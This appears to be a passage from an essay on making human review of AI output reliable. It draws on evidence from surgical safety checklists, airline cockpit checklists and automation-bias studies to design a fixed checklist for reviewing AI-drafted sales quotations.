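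The record also makes a skipped review easier to spot. If the software won't show its answer until the pathologist enters a finding, the checkpoint becomes a hard gate, and the log records that the finding came first. A pathologist could still skip the review by clicking "defer" on every slide and then copying the AI. But pathologists in the Paige study initially deferred on only about 11% of slides, so someone who defers on 60% would stand out.

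Insurers could use the same method for denials. A medical director would read the patient's record and enter a decision before seeing the software's recommendation. A regulator could then see how often the software had changed a director's mind, which a count of rejected denials doesn't show.

However, recording first judgments can change how people use the AI's advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a human resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. A pathologist who worries that changing a diagnosis looks incompetent may stick with a wrong one. Reporting only team totals, as with planted errors, would ease that pressure, and so would counting a corrected miss as a success.

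## The surgical safety checklist: what happened when completion became mandatory

A record of first judgments can show how often an AI system changed a pathologist's mind, but not whether any patient lived longer as a result. The best evidence on whether a checkpoint helps patients survive comes from an older one that involves no AI. In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical safety checklist of 19 items that the surgical team confirms aloud. By 2015, more than 4,100 hospitals in 122 countries required it, according to *Implementation of safety checklists in surgery* (Gillespie and Marshall, 2015). Researchers have compared death rates before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, and have filmed teams to see whether they did the checks they recorded as done.

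### Three pauses

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) lists the checklist's items, which the team goes through in three pauses.

| Pause | What the team confirms | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | The patient's identity, consent, operation and site; allergies; breathing risks; a working oxygen monitor; preparations for heavy blood loss | Putting the wrong patient to sleep, or starting without the right equipment at hand |
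| Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; the patient, site and operation again; expected difficulties; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display | Operating on the wrong side, or an infection because someone forgot the antibiotics |
| Before the patient leaves the theatre | The name of the operation; the count of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment problems; concerns about recovery | Leaving a sponge inside the patient, or sending tissue to the laboratory under the wrong name |

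Each pause comes just before a different mistake becomes hard to undo. The patient is awake only for the first, when they can still say which knee hurts. By the last, the surgeon can no longer undo a cut on the wrong side but can still remove a sponge left in the patient without a second operation.

The checklist's scope is also clear, since most items have a yes-or-no answer and emergencies during surgery have their own checklists. Its weak point is enforcement, because even where a government requires the checklist, nothing physically stops a surgeon from cutting before the team has finished it. In practice, this makes it more like an optional sign-off than a hard gate.

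### Deaths fell by almost half in eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterward. The share who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with any major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

These hospitals had a lot of help introducing the checklist. Each had a local investigator to lead the project, support from management and a full-time data collector. The researchers first measured how each hospital was doing and told the local investigator where the hospital fell short. Staff then learned about the checklist through lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited every site.

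Even so, teams skipped many steps. Haynes and colleagues tracked six measurable steps, such as counting the sponges. Teams did all six for 56.7% of patients, up from 34.2%. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%.

The results from individual hospitals make it hard to say what caused the improvement. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, mostly because far fewer wounds became infected. The share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, so the checklist is a believable explanation. But at another hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though teams were already doing all six steps for 94% of patients and that figure didn't change.

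Nobody measured the introductions and briefings, but they may have helped at the second hospital. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. Even without the first hospital, the overall complication rate would still have fallen from about 10% to 7%.

### Ontario required hospitals to publish their completion rates

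From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and the figure never fell below 98% after that.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist. At each hospital, the first three-month period ended three months before the introduction and the second began three months after it. Together, the two periods covered more than 200,000 operations. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

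The checklist may still have had a modest benefit. If it caused the whole fall in deaths, it saved about 64 lives in the 106,370 operations of the second period. The data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, a range that excludes the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals.

The hospitals reported their own completion rates. Typically, a coordinator, often a nurse in the operating theatre, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. The hospital then published the total under its own name. The coordinator could record "yes" without penalty, but a "no" made the hospital look unsafe.

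### Why the two studies disagree

Urbach and Haynes debated this in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), published in the medical journal BMJ. Haynes and Atul Gawande, a co-author of the first study, wrote that Urbach had measured the effect only three months after the checklist's introduction. They also objected that his figures included many outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, from which few people die.

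Neither objection is very strong. The first study began collecting results in the first week of checklist use, so it allowed even less time for an effect to appear. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results with longer periods. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate in Ontario fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative fall of about 8%, which is much the same as for all patients.

A better explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the checklist without performing it. A rough calculation shows how common this would have to be. Suppose that the checklist cuts deaths by 46%, as in the first study, when a team performs it as well as those teams did, and otherwise has no effect. If teams perform it that well in a share *f* of operations, deaths fall by *f* × 46%. Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8.5%, so

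f = 8.5 ÷ 46 ≈ 18%

Teams would have performed the checklist properly in fewer than one operation in five while reporting that they completed it in at least 98%. If the true fall in deaths was 20%, the largest fall reasonably consistent with the data, *f* would be 43%. That is low but not absurd, since Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations.

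It is less clear that a lack of training was to blame. Ontario didn't require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with an educational programme or some other special effort. If training explains the difference, its quality must have mattered more than whether a hospital offered any.

On the other side of the BMJ debate, Urbach and Justin Dimick argued that the original effect was too large to believe. They said that modern hospitals already required most of the steps, and that nobody had shown that any single step reduced surgical deaths. They also pointed out that the most striking results tend to come from selected hospitals or patients.

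At the Dutch hospital, for example, patients' odds of dying were less than a quarter of what they had been before the checklist was introduced when the team completed all of it, and 57% higher when the team skipped it. But staff were more likely to skip it in emergencies and for the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. A company would run into the same problem if it judged human review by comparing the AI outputs its staff had checked with those they had skipped.

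By 2019, researchers had published only one randomized trial of the checklist, from two Norwegian hospitals. It found fewer complications but no statistically significant fall in deaths. Critics objected that the researchers had left out patients whose teams were supposed to use the checklist but didn't, which can make any intervention look better than it is.

### Scotland gave hospitals more support

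Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6.8 million operations from 2000 to 2014. Deaths fell from 0.76 to 0.46 per 100 operations, according to healthandcare.scot's *Deaths after surgery fall across Scotland* (2019). MDDUS's *Post-surgical deaths in Scotland fall by a third* (2019) reports a 36.6% reduction since the checklist was introduced.

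Patients admitted without surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is unlikely to explain the fall. But the safety programme included other surgical measures, which would also have helped only surgical patients. HealthDay (2019) attributes the fall only partly to the checklist. Haynes and a clinical director of the Scottish Government also helped write the study, and both had reason to hope for a good result. The result may still be right, but a replication by a team with no stake in the checklist would be more convincing.

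South Carolina offered its hospitals coaching, team training and support from other participants. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% in the hospitals that completed the programme, but it had no overall effect across the state. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it might have improved without it. Haynes and Gawande accept this possibility but argue that even motivated teams need a good tool.

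The checklist probably saves some lives when teams perform it properly, especially in hospitals that had been neglecting basic steps. It probably doesn't halve deaths in hospitals that were already doing most of those steps. The evidence that a mandate alone helps is much weaker. According to Haynes and Gawande, England also required the checklist early without helping hospitals introduce it. As a result, hospitals documented the checklist at very high rates but used it inconsistently.

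### What teams recorded and what they did

There is evidence apart from the death rates that teams ticked boxes without performing the checks. Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, studied a children's hospital whose records showed that teams had completed the pause before the first cut in 100% of operations. According to Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, the study's observers found that teams had left out most of the items or had not carried them out as intended.

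Other hospitals' records also looked much better than what observers saw. At five UK hospitals, audits showed that teams used the checklist in 95% of operations, but observers heard them share all the required information in only 55%. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) found observed compliance of 3.5% at a hospital that had documented 100%. These studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

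More than 90% of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. Biffl and colleagues then had theatre staff at ten hospitals observe 854 operations without telling the teams. Before the first cut, teams confirmed the patient and the operation in at least 95% of cases. They discussed expected blood loss in 19%, displayed essential scans in 36% and introduced themselves in 30%. Some observers reported that most of the team wasn't paying attention.

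Some of these omissions were probably sensible. People who work together every day don't need to introduce themselves, and a surgeon may have little to say about blood loss before a routine hernia repair. But if staff get used to skipping items that don't matter, they may also skip one that does. It would be safer for the hospital to remove items that are irrelevant to a type of operation than to let each team decide on the day.

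### The same 45 operations on video

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compares checklist records with video of the same 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The theatre had an OR Black Box, a system that records video, sound and the patient's vital signs. A nurse ticked the checklist items in the patient's electronic record. The researchers watched the video and counted an item as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right time.

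On average, the nurses had ticked 89% of the items, but the video showed that 47% had been done. The table lists some of the items from the first two pauses.

| Item | Completed on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the first cut | 100% | 100% |
| Difficulties the surgeon expects | 69% | 91% |
| Difficulties the anaesthesia team expects | 22% | 89% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
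| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |

The researchers scored strictly, counting a check as incomplete if nobody mentioned it, whereas a nurse might tick the item because they saw a colleague do it. For example, the teams had checked the anaesthesia machine but rarely said so. The video therefore doesn't show that the teams neglected half of the safety steps.

The nurses ticked the item for introductions in 43 of the 45 operations, but the video showed introductions in only three. This discrepancy is harder to dismiss because a team can't make introductions silently.

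In the records for 31 of the operations, the nurses had ticked almost every item in the first pause, while in the other 14 they had left most of the anaesthesia team's items blank. This difference looks more like two habits of filling in a form than two ways of preparing a patient. A hospital could search its records for such patterns before paying for any cameras.

The typical pause before the first cut lasted 42 seconds, or about five seconds for each of the eight items on the local list. In five seconds, a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse can confirm a name but can hardly discuss what might go wrong.

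One theatre in one hospital can't represent surgery in general, but a Belgian study found almost the same gap. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) examined the pause before the start of 212 blood vessel procedures. Teams reported completing 95.5% of the checklist items, but video showed that they completed 46.8%.

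### People leave before the last pause

Surgical teams are much better at the pause before the first cut than at the one before the patient leaves the theatre. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues (2019) observed 72 of the earlier pauses at the University Hospital in Basel, and teams completed nearly every item in 96–100% of them. The teams carried out only seven of 32 final pauses correctly. In the other 25, the surgeon or nurses had already left the theatre, or the anaesthetist was busy elsewhere.

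Teams openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of the observations, so they may have behaved better than usual. That can't easily explain the difference between the pauses, because the same observers watched both. The difference also appears in a much larger set of recordings. *Remote assessment of real-world surgical safety checklist performance* covers 7,243 operations at seven North American hospitals, where teams held the pause before the first cut in 98.4% of operations and a final discussion in 62.3%.

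Everyone needed for the first cut has to be in the room anyway, so the earlier pause requires only their attention. At the end, the surgeon may have another patient waiting, but if the team holds the final pause sooner, the nurses may not have finished counting the sponges and instruments. Teams in Copenhagen did this count in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they closed the wound, so a sponge could still go missing after the count.

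A hospital could split the last pause in two. The team would confirm the count just before closing the wound, and the surgeon would discuss recovery with the others before leaving the table. None of these studies tested this, but each check would happen when the right people are present and the information is ready. Timing matters for checks on AI output too. A manager is more likely to review a quotation properly while the customer's email is still open than after moving on to other work.

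### What helped teams perform the checks

Levy and other researchers later tried to fix the problem at a children's hospital and reported the results in *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist* (Rogers, Kao and colleagues, 2014). According to ECRI (2014), a patient safety organisation, the hospital had expected surgeons to run the checklist but had never specified their role. The hospital adapted the list to its needs with help from staff, clarified what each item meant and standardised how teams should go through it. Adherence rose from 30% to 96% of operations in two years.

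The partners who filed *Mack v. Anderson* in Chicago had the same problem of unclear responsibility. Responsibility for the checklist was still unclear in Copenhagen in 2021, where nurses, nurse anaesthetists, anaesthetists and surgeons each started the first pause in some operations, and the gynaecologists took part in only two of the 45. Møller and colleagues suggest that the theatre nurse could start the checklist, since the nurse is present throughout, but this would work only if the surgeon stops when the nurse asks.

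Rennie and colleagues found that more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause and less likely to complete it thoroughly. These surgeons may have felt that they didn't need it. But the pause also gives a junior nurse the chance to point out that the scan on the screen belongs to someone else, when the nurse may find it hard to interrupt a surgeon who has already begun.

Gillespie and Marshall reviewed 35 studies and concluded that teams were more likely to keep using the checklist when doctors led its introduction and staff helped tailor it. Training is popular, but the evidence on it is limited. Sixteen of the studies reported educational sessions, but few described how long these lasted or what they covered. Some hospitals required nurses but not doctors to attend. Researchers who checked whether the improvement lasted followed teams for no more than a year.

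A study of a children's hospital, summarised by ECRI (2016), reports longer-term results. Adherence to the pause before the first cut rose from 30% in 2011 to 95% in 2015, and staff made more "good catches", where they stopped a potentially harmful event in time. This evidence is useful because it covers what the checklist caught as well as whether teams completed it. However, some of the increase in good catches could come from staff becoming more willing to report near misses.

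Moving the checklist onto a screen doesn't solve the problem by itself. The Belgian teams used a paper version for 70 procedures and an electronic one for 142. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) note that teams completed fewer items with the electronic version but communicated about equally well with both. Turley and Brindle found the second result reassuring because they had worried that screens would make communication worse.

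### Using cameras to check the record

Turley and Brindle also explain why hospitals' own audits are unreliable. The person who reports that the team completed the checklist is often a member of that team and may be under pressure to report good results. An outside observer avoids this conflict but costs money, can watch only a few operations and may change how the team behaves. Staff gradually get used to a permanent recorder, and the one in Copenhagen had been running for almost a year when the study took place.

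A hospital would only need to watch a sample of its operations. In Copenhagen, the three pauses typically lasted 1.8, 0.7 and 0.7 minutes, so watching the pauses from 20 operations would take a little over an hour, plus the time to find and score them. If scores vary as much as they did there, watching 20 operations would be enough to estimate the average share of completed items to within about six percentage points, which is more than enough to distinguish a hospital at 47% from one at 90%.

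The Copenhagen researchers turned off the recording system if patients or staff didn't consent. If the teams that refuse are also the ones that skip the checklist, the videos will overstate how often the hospital's teams complete it. Staff may also fear that managers or lawyers will use the videos against them. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a survey of views in France, describes a culture of secrecy about what happens during surgery, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A hospital could show each team its own recordings and, as with planted errors, report only combined results.

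Researchers also need to establish how much patients benefit when teams complete more of the checklist. In Copenhagen, eight of the 45 patients were back in hospital within 30 days. Their teams had completed about as much of the checklist as the others, but eight patients are far too few to settle the question. A larger study could repeat the Ontario comparison using completion rates from video and adjusting for how sick the patients were. The case for the checklist would be much stronger if deaths fell only where teams performed the checks, but Urbach's doubts would look justified if deaths fell by the same amount everywhere.

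## Cockpit and emergency checklists: a check that stays the same length under pressure

Surgical teams often recorded checks as done when they had rushed or skipped them, and a busy reviewer of AI output can do the same. If told to "check the draft for accuracy", a reviewer with ten minutes will check less than one with an hour, and afterwards nobody can say what was left out. Airlines deal with this by setting the checklist items in advance. A crew running late has the same checklist as one that is early, and if there isn't time to finish it, the aircraft should wait.

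### How a cockpit checklist works

In the NASA study *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) examined the checklists that airline pilots use on every flight. They observed 42 crews on 72 flights and interviewed 15 pilots from seven US airlines.

At most airlines, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One then reads out each item on the list, both look at the control, and the other says how it is set. The checklist is therefore a second look at work the crew believes it has finished. Much of the study's advice is about protecting that second look when the crew is busy.

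It helps to keep the list short. On the Boeing 757, one airline required its crews to check 50 items between starting the engines and taking off, and another required 13. Degani and Wiener cite an estimate from nuclear power plants that people overlook about one item in a hundred on a list they can't mark, and three in a thousand if they can tick items off. If every item carries the same risk *e*, the chance of missing at least one of *n* items is

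1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Without ticks, the chance of missing at least one item is 39% for a list of 50 and 12% for a list of 13. With ticks, it falls to 14% and 4%. The airline with 50 items wasn't necessarily wrong, because pilots aren't power plant operators and an item left off the shorter list isn't checked a second time. But each extra item makes the crew more likely to miss one of the others.

The most critical items should come first on a checklist, because pilots usually start it at a quiet moment and are more likely to be interrupted the longer it goes on. Each item must also come at a point when the crew can check it. One crew reported that in about three quarters of departures from Denver, the fuel check on its airline's list came before the fuel was on board. The crew put the check off, forgot it, and noticed ten minutes after take-off that nobody had refuelled the aircraft.

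Degani and Wiener want pilots to answer checklist items with the actual setting wherever possible. They quote a tired pilot who answered "checked and set" while the instruments still showed the speed for the previous landing. Reading out the speed would have taken no longer, and it is harder to do without looking at the instruments.

The crew also has to remember to start each checklist. Many pilots tie each one to an event, such as the doors closing or the controller's permission to taxi. These cues were mostly personal habits that no procedure required, and a pilot who is busy when the event happens may not get another reminder. At the end, one pilot should say that the checklist is complete, so that both can move on to other tasks.

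One US airline had its crews restart the checklist after an interruption. Degani and Wiener consider this reasonable only for a short list, and a crew interrupted at item 70 of 76 seems very unlikely to start over. Other airlines told pilots to call out the item where they had stopped, but the pilots said they rarely did.

A short list can also be too easy to memorise. Two of the six crews Degani watched on the 757 left the checklist card in its slot for almost an entire flight. Both flights were short and came at the end of the day, and the researchers suspected that the crews were tempted to do without the card because the list was short.

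### What crews do with the list

Many airlines revised their checklists in response to this work. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) later examined how crews used them. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 departures, and 194 of them, about three per flight, involved checklists.

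| What the pilots did | Times |
|---|---|
| Used the list to set up the aircraft, instead of setting it up first and then checking | 48 |
| Answered without looking, or said an item was set when it wasn't | 43 |
| Left out an item, gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer, or didn't call the list complete | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Forgot to call for the list | 13 |

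Pilots who use the list to set up the aircraft save time but lose the second check of their work. The wording of an item can also lead pilots to miss part of a check. "Hydraulics: checked and on" referred to gauges on one panel and switches on another, and some pilots looked only at the switches. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a pilot who hears "Pressurization?", glances at one selector on a panel with eight controls, and answers "Set". An item that covers several things needs a separate answer for each.

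These crews still did far better than the surgical teams. One airline's lists had 197 challenges and responses in total, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated on well under 1% of the opportunities. Pilots forgot to call for a list 13 times, but the other pilot suggested it in ten of those cases, so crews omitted a list altogether only three times. But the crews knew someone was watching them, and a single observer can't see everything.

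Fifteen of the flights were running late, and their crews made no more deviations than the others. We would hope for this result from a fixed procedure, but the sample is small. An earlier study of accidents that investigators attributed to crew error found that 55% of the flights had been running late, a considerably higher share than among flights without accidents. Delay may matter mostly when it coincides with other problems.

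Only 14% of deviations from checklist procedures were corrected. Counting deviations of all kinds, captains corrected 28% of those that first officers made while flying, while first officers corrected 12% of those that captains made while flying. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been more reluctant to speak up. A company could have the same problem if it asked a new employee to check the sales director's quotations.

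In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations also had no effect that the observer could see. Pilots therefore get almost no warning that their checking habits are getting worse, since the control they didn't look at is nearly always in the right position.

### Northwest 255: nobody started the list

On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the official US investigation, found that the pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that let an aircraft fly at take-off speed.

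The taxi checklist was the only checklist before take-off that included the flaps. The airline's pilots normally ran it within a minute or two of starting to taxi. But the airport had just changed runways, so the first officer had to take down new weather information and then check whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter runway. The captain missed a turn, and a controller gave them a new route. According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, an account by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, by the time the first officer had finished, the aircraft was well past the place where he would usually have extended the flaps. He may have assumed he had already done so.

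The captain was supposed to call for each checklist, and the first officer to prompt him if he didn't. In practice, the first officer had been starting them himself, so when he was distracted, nobody else was keeping track.

The crew had time to check the flaps. The aircraft stood on the runway with its brakes set for almost a minute, waiting for permission to take off, and a glance at the flap lever takes a second or two. But they had no reason to look. Degani and Wiener therefore recommend checking the flaps twice, once early in the taxi and again before take-off. They would repeat the check for only one or two of the most dangerous items, because repeating many would make the checklist long again.

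Even a crew that runs the check can miss a wrong setting. A year later, Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed after taking off from Dallas, also with its flaps up. When the crew reached the flaps on the checklist, the first officer gave the correct answer, "fifteen fifteen green light". The cockpit recording showed that he answered less than a second after the challenge, which left him little time to look. Although he named the settings, as Degani and Wiener recommend, he seems to have recited them without checking.

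### Why the warning stayed silent

The aircraft in Detroit had a take-off warning system to catch this mistake. It compared the flap setting the crew had entered into a computer with the position of the flap lever. If the two disagreed while the aircraft was on the ground, advancing either throttle past a third of its range should have set off a horn and a voice naming the problem. The crew had entered 11 degrees, the lever was in the retracted position, and both throttles were fully forward, but the cockpit recording contains no warning.

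Investigators traced the silence to a circuit breaker that wasn't supplying the system with power. A stall warning on the same supply was also missing from the recording, while a second stall warning on another supply worked. Someone may have switched the breaker off, it may have tripped unnoticed, or it may have looked closed without carrying current. The wreckage was too badly damaged for investigators to tell which. Flight Safety Foundation (1989) reports that a pilot travelling in the cockpit heard the system's "flaps, flaps" warning at the previous airport, so it had apparently worked earlier that day.

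The broken system was worse than no system, because the pilots expected a warning if the flaps were wrong and were reassured when none came. When the aircraft struggled to climb, they apparently thought they had flown into a sudden change of wind, which controllers had been warning about.

*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) lists two crashes besides Northwest 255 in which the flaps weren't set and the warning failed: Delta 1141 and one in Madrid in August 2008. It also counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators blamed mainly on the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist didn't catch it.

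Accident records make these warnings look less reliable than they are, because when a warning works, the crew abandons the take-off and there is no accident to record. Pilots have filed numerous reports of this happening. The warning is well worth having, but the crew needs to be able to tell "no problem found" from "not working".

The furniture company would have the same difficulty with software that marks wrong prices in red. A quotation without red marks might be correct, or the software might have lost its connection to the price list. The software should display a result even when every price is correct, such as "6 of 6 prices match today's list", and keep the send button disabled until a result appears.

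### Emergencies with and without a list

None of these flights had a comparison group, so they can't show how much a checklist helps people under pressure. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*. They put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team had a set of written checklists for half of its scenarios, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the rest.

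Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with them. The risk of missing a step was still about 72% lower after adjusting for differences between hospitals and scenarios, and for practice and tiredness.

This is stronger evidence than the before-and-after studies of the WHO checklist, because the same teams worked both with and without a list, in random order. But nobody's life was at stake, and the teams knew when they had a list. The researchers counted known steps, which checklists handle well, so the trial provides little evidence about problems that no list anticipates. Atul Gawande, a co-author of the first WHO checklist study, also worked on this one.

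The trial shows that skilled people under stress forget steps they know, and that a page of text can prevent most of those omissions. It doesn't prove that a list would help someone reviewing an AI draft, because a crisis checklist tells a team what to do next, while the reviewer is checking work that already exists.

### Judging AI output against the clock

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but in 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate because of an incorrect one from the AI.

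Time pressure didn't make the experts give in to the AI more often, though with only 28 people, the study could have missed a modest increase. Time pressure did appear to make the consequences worse, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the AI's wrong estimates and became less accurate. A company that tracked only how often its reviewers gave in to the AI might conclude that deadlines did no harm.

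An earlier experiment, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), varied how long people had for each decision. People with more time were better at moving away from a wrong AI prediction. The researchers then gave people more time and an explanation on the cases where the AI was least confident, which helped them when the AI was wrong. This is a sensible way to divide a fixed number of hours if the AI's confidence is a reasonable guide to its mistakes.

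Both experiments involved judgements that people can rush. A pathologist can estimate a percentage in five seconds or fifty and write down a number either way. To compare a discount with a signed agreement, though, a reviewer has to open the agreement. Neither experiment tested a fixed list of such comparisons, so the case for using one on AI drafts rests on the cockpit and operating-room evidence and on the fact that a skipped comparison is much easier to detect than a hasty judgement.

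### Rewriting "check the draft for accuracy"

This illustrative table expands the comparisons suggested earlier for the furniture company's quotations into a full review scope. It lists the checks in a fixed order, with a pass test and a time for each. The times are guesses that the company should replace with measurements from a busy day.

| Item | Source to open | Pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
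| 1. Product and quantity | The customer's email | The draft has the product and number the customer asked for | 40 s |
| 2. Unit price | Today's price list | The price is the same for that product | 40 s |
| 3. Discount | The signed agreement | The percentage is the same and the agreement is still in force | 60 s |
| 4. Total | A calculator | Quantity × price × (1 − discount) gives the total in the draft | 30 s |
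| 5. Delivery date | The stock system | The promised date is no earlier than the date in the system | 50 s |

Anything else fails, including a source that won't open. The email comes first because the other items depend on what the customer wants. The price and discount follow because mistakes there are likely to cost the most.

For each item, the manager enters the value from the source, without copying it from the draft. For forty desks at $200 with a 10% discount, the first four entries are 40, $200, 10% and $7,200. A manager could tick five boxes from habit, much as Delta's first officer recited the flap setting, but entering the right discount is difficult without looking it up. Software can then compare the entries with the draft, and the manager makes the same number of entries whether the quotation passes or fails.

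The list should open by itself when the salesperson marks the draft as ready, so nobody has to remember to open it. The send button works only after all five items have passed. If anyone edits the quotation after that, the results disappear and the manager starts the list again.

The manager also restarts the list after an interruption, which adds at most 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the time the whole list takes. This wouldn't work for a brief with 60 citations, where restarting could waste almost three hours. In a long check, the reviewer needs to make a written mark after each unit, such as the line per citation in a law firm's log, so that they repeat only the unfinished unit.

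Fixed times also show when there is too much work. In seven hours, one manager can review 114 quotations at 220 seconds each. If 150 arrive, the other 36 must go to a colleague or wait until the next day. Under the old instruction, the manager could have got through all 150 by giving each one less attention, without the company knowing.

When there isn't time to check everything, the manager holds the quotation or sends a smaller one. If a customer wants prices for six products by five o'clock and it is ten to five, the manager can finish only two at the full 220 seconds each. The company sends a quotation for those two and promises the other four in the morning. The law firm does the same when it cuts its brief from 60 citations to 20. The manager may never save time by checking all six products for price but not for discount.

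A late quotation will sometimes lose the order, as salespeople will point out, and the company should then decide whether it would rather pay for more reviewing hours. Degani and Wiener describe a case in which managers left that decision to the people doing the check. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 188 people. An operations manager had earlier written a memo telling staff to put pressure on the first officer if he wasn't moving fast enough.

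### Faults that are not on the list

A short list covers only the faults somebody thought of, which is the strongest argument against it. The AI system might include free installation, which the company doesn't offer, or mention another customer's discount, and the quotation would still pass all five items. A manager busy entering numbers may be less likely to notice than one who reads the quotation with an open mind.

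Degani and Wiener report the same argument in airlines, where some people want a checklist to include almost everything the crew sets and others want only the items that could cause an accident. They add that a company's lawyers will always prefer to include a doubtful item, and that a short list is hard to defend after an accident involving something it left out. They lean towards the short list but don't expect the industry ever to agree on what to include.

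How much the company loses depends on how many faults are off the list. Suppose that open-ended reading catches a share *d* of all faults, while the list catches 90% of the faults it covers and none of the others. If a share *u* of faults is off the list, the list catches more whenever

0.9 × (1 − u) > d

With the detection rate of 0.5 used earlier for careful review, the list is better if fewer than 44% of faults are missing from it. With the rate of 0.2 for hasty review, the limit rises to 78%. The 90% figure is an assumption, and the formula treats all faults as equally serious, though some, such as an invented promise of free installation, may be more serious than others. Still, the result suggests that the list has the greatest advantage when reviewers are busiest.

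The company can also restrict the AI system to filling in the product, quantity, price, discount, total and date on a standard form, so that it has no field in which to offer free installation. Quotations that need free text can go to someone who has time set aside to read them from beginning to end. There should be few enough of these for that person to read them properly.

The list should change as the company learns. Each month, somebody can review the faults that customers reported and those that a second reader found in a sample of approved quotations. If the same unlisted fault keeps appearing, the company should add it. To keep the list at five items, the company could move the arithmetic check to software that reports a positive result, which would free 30 seconds of the manager's time for the new item.
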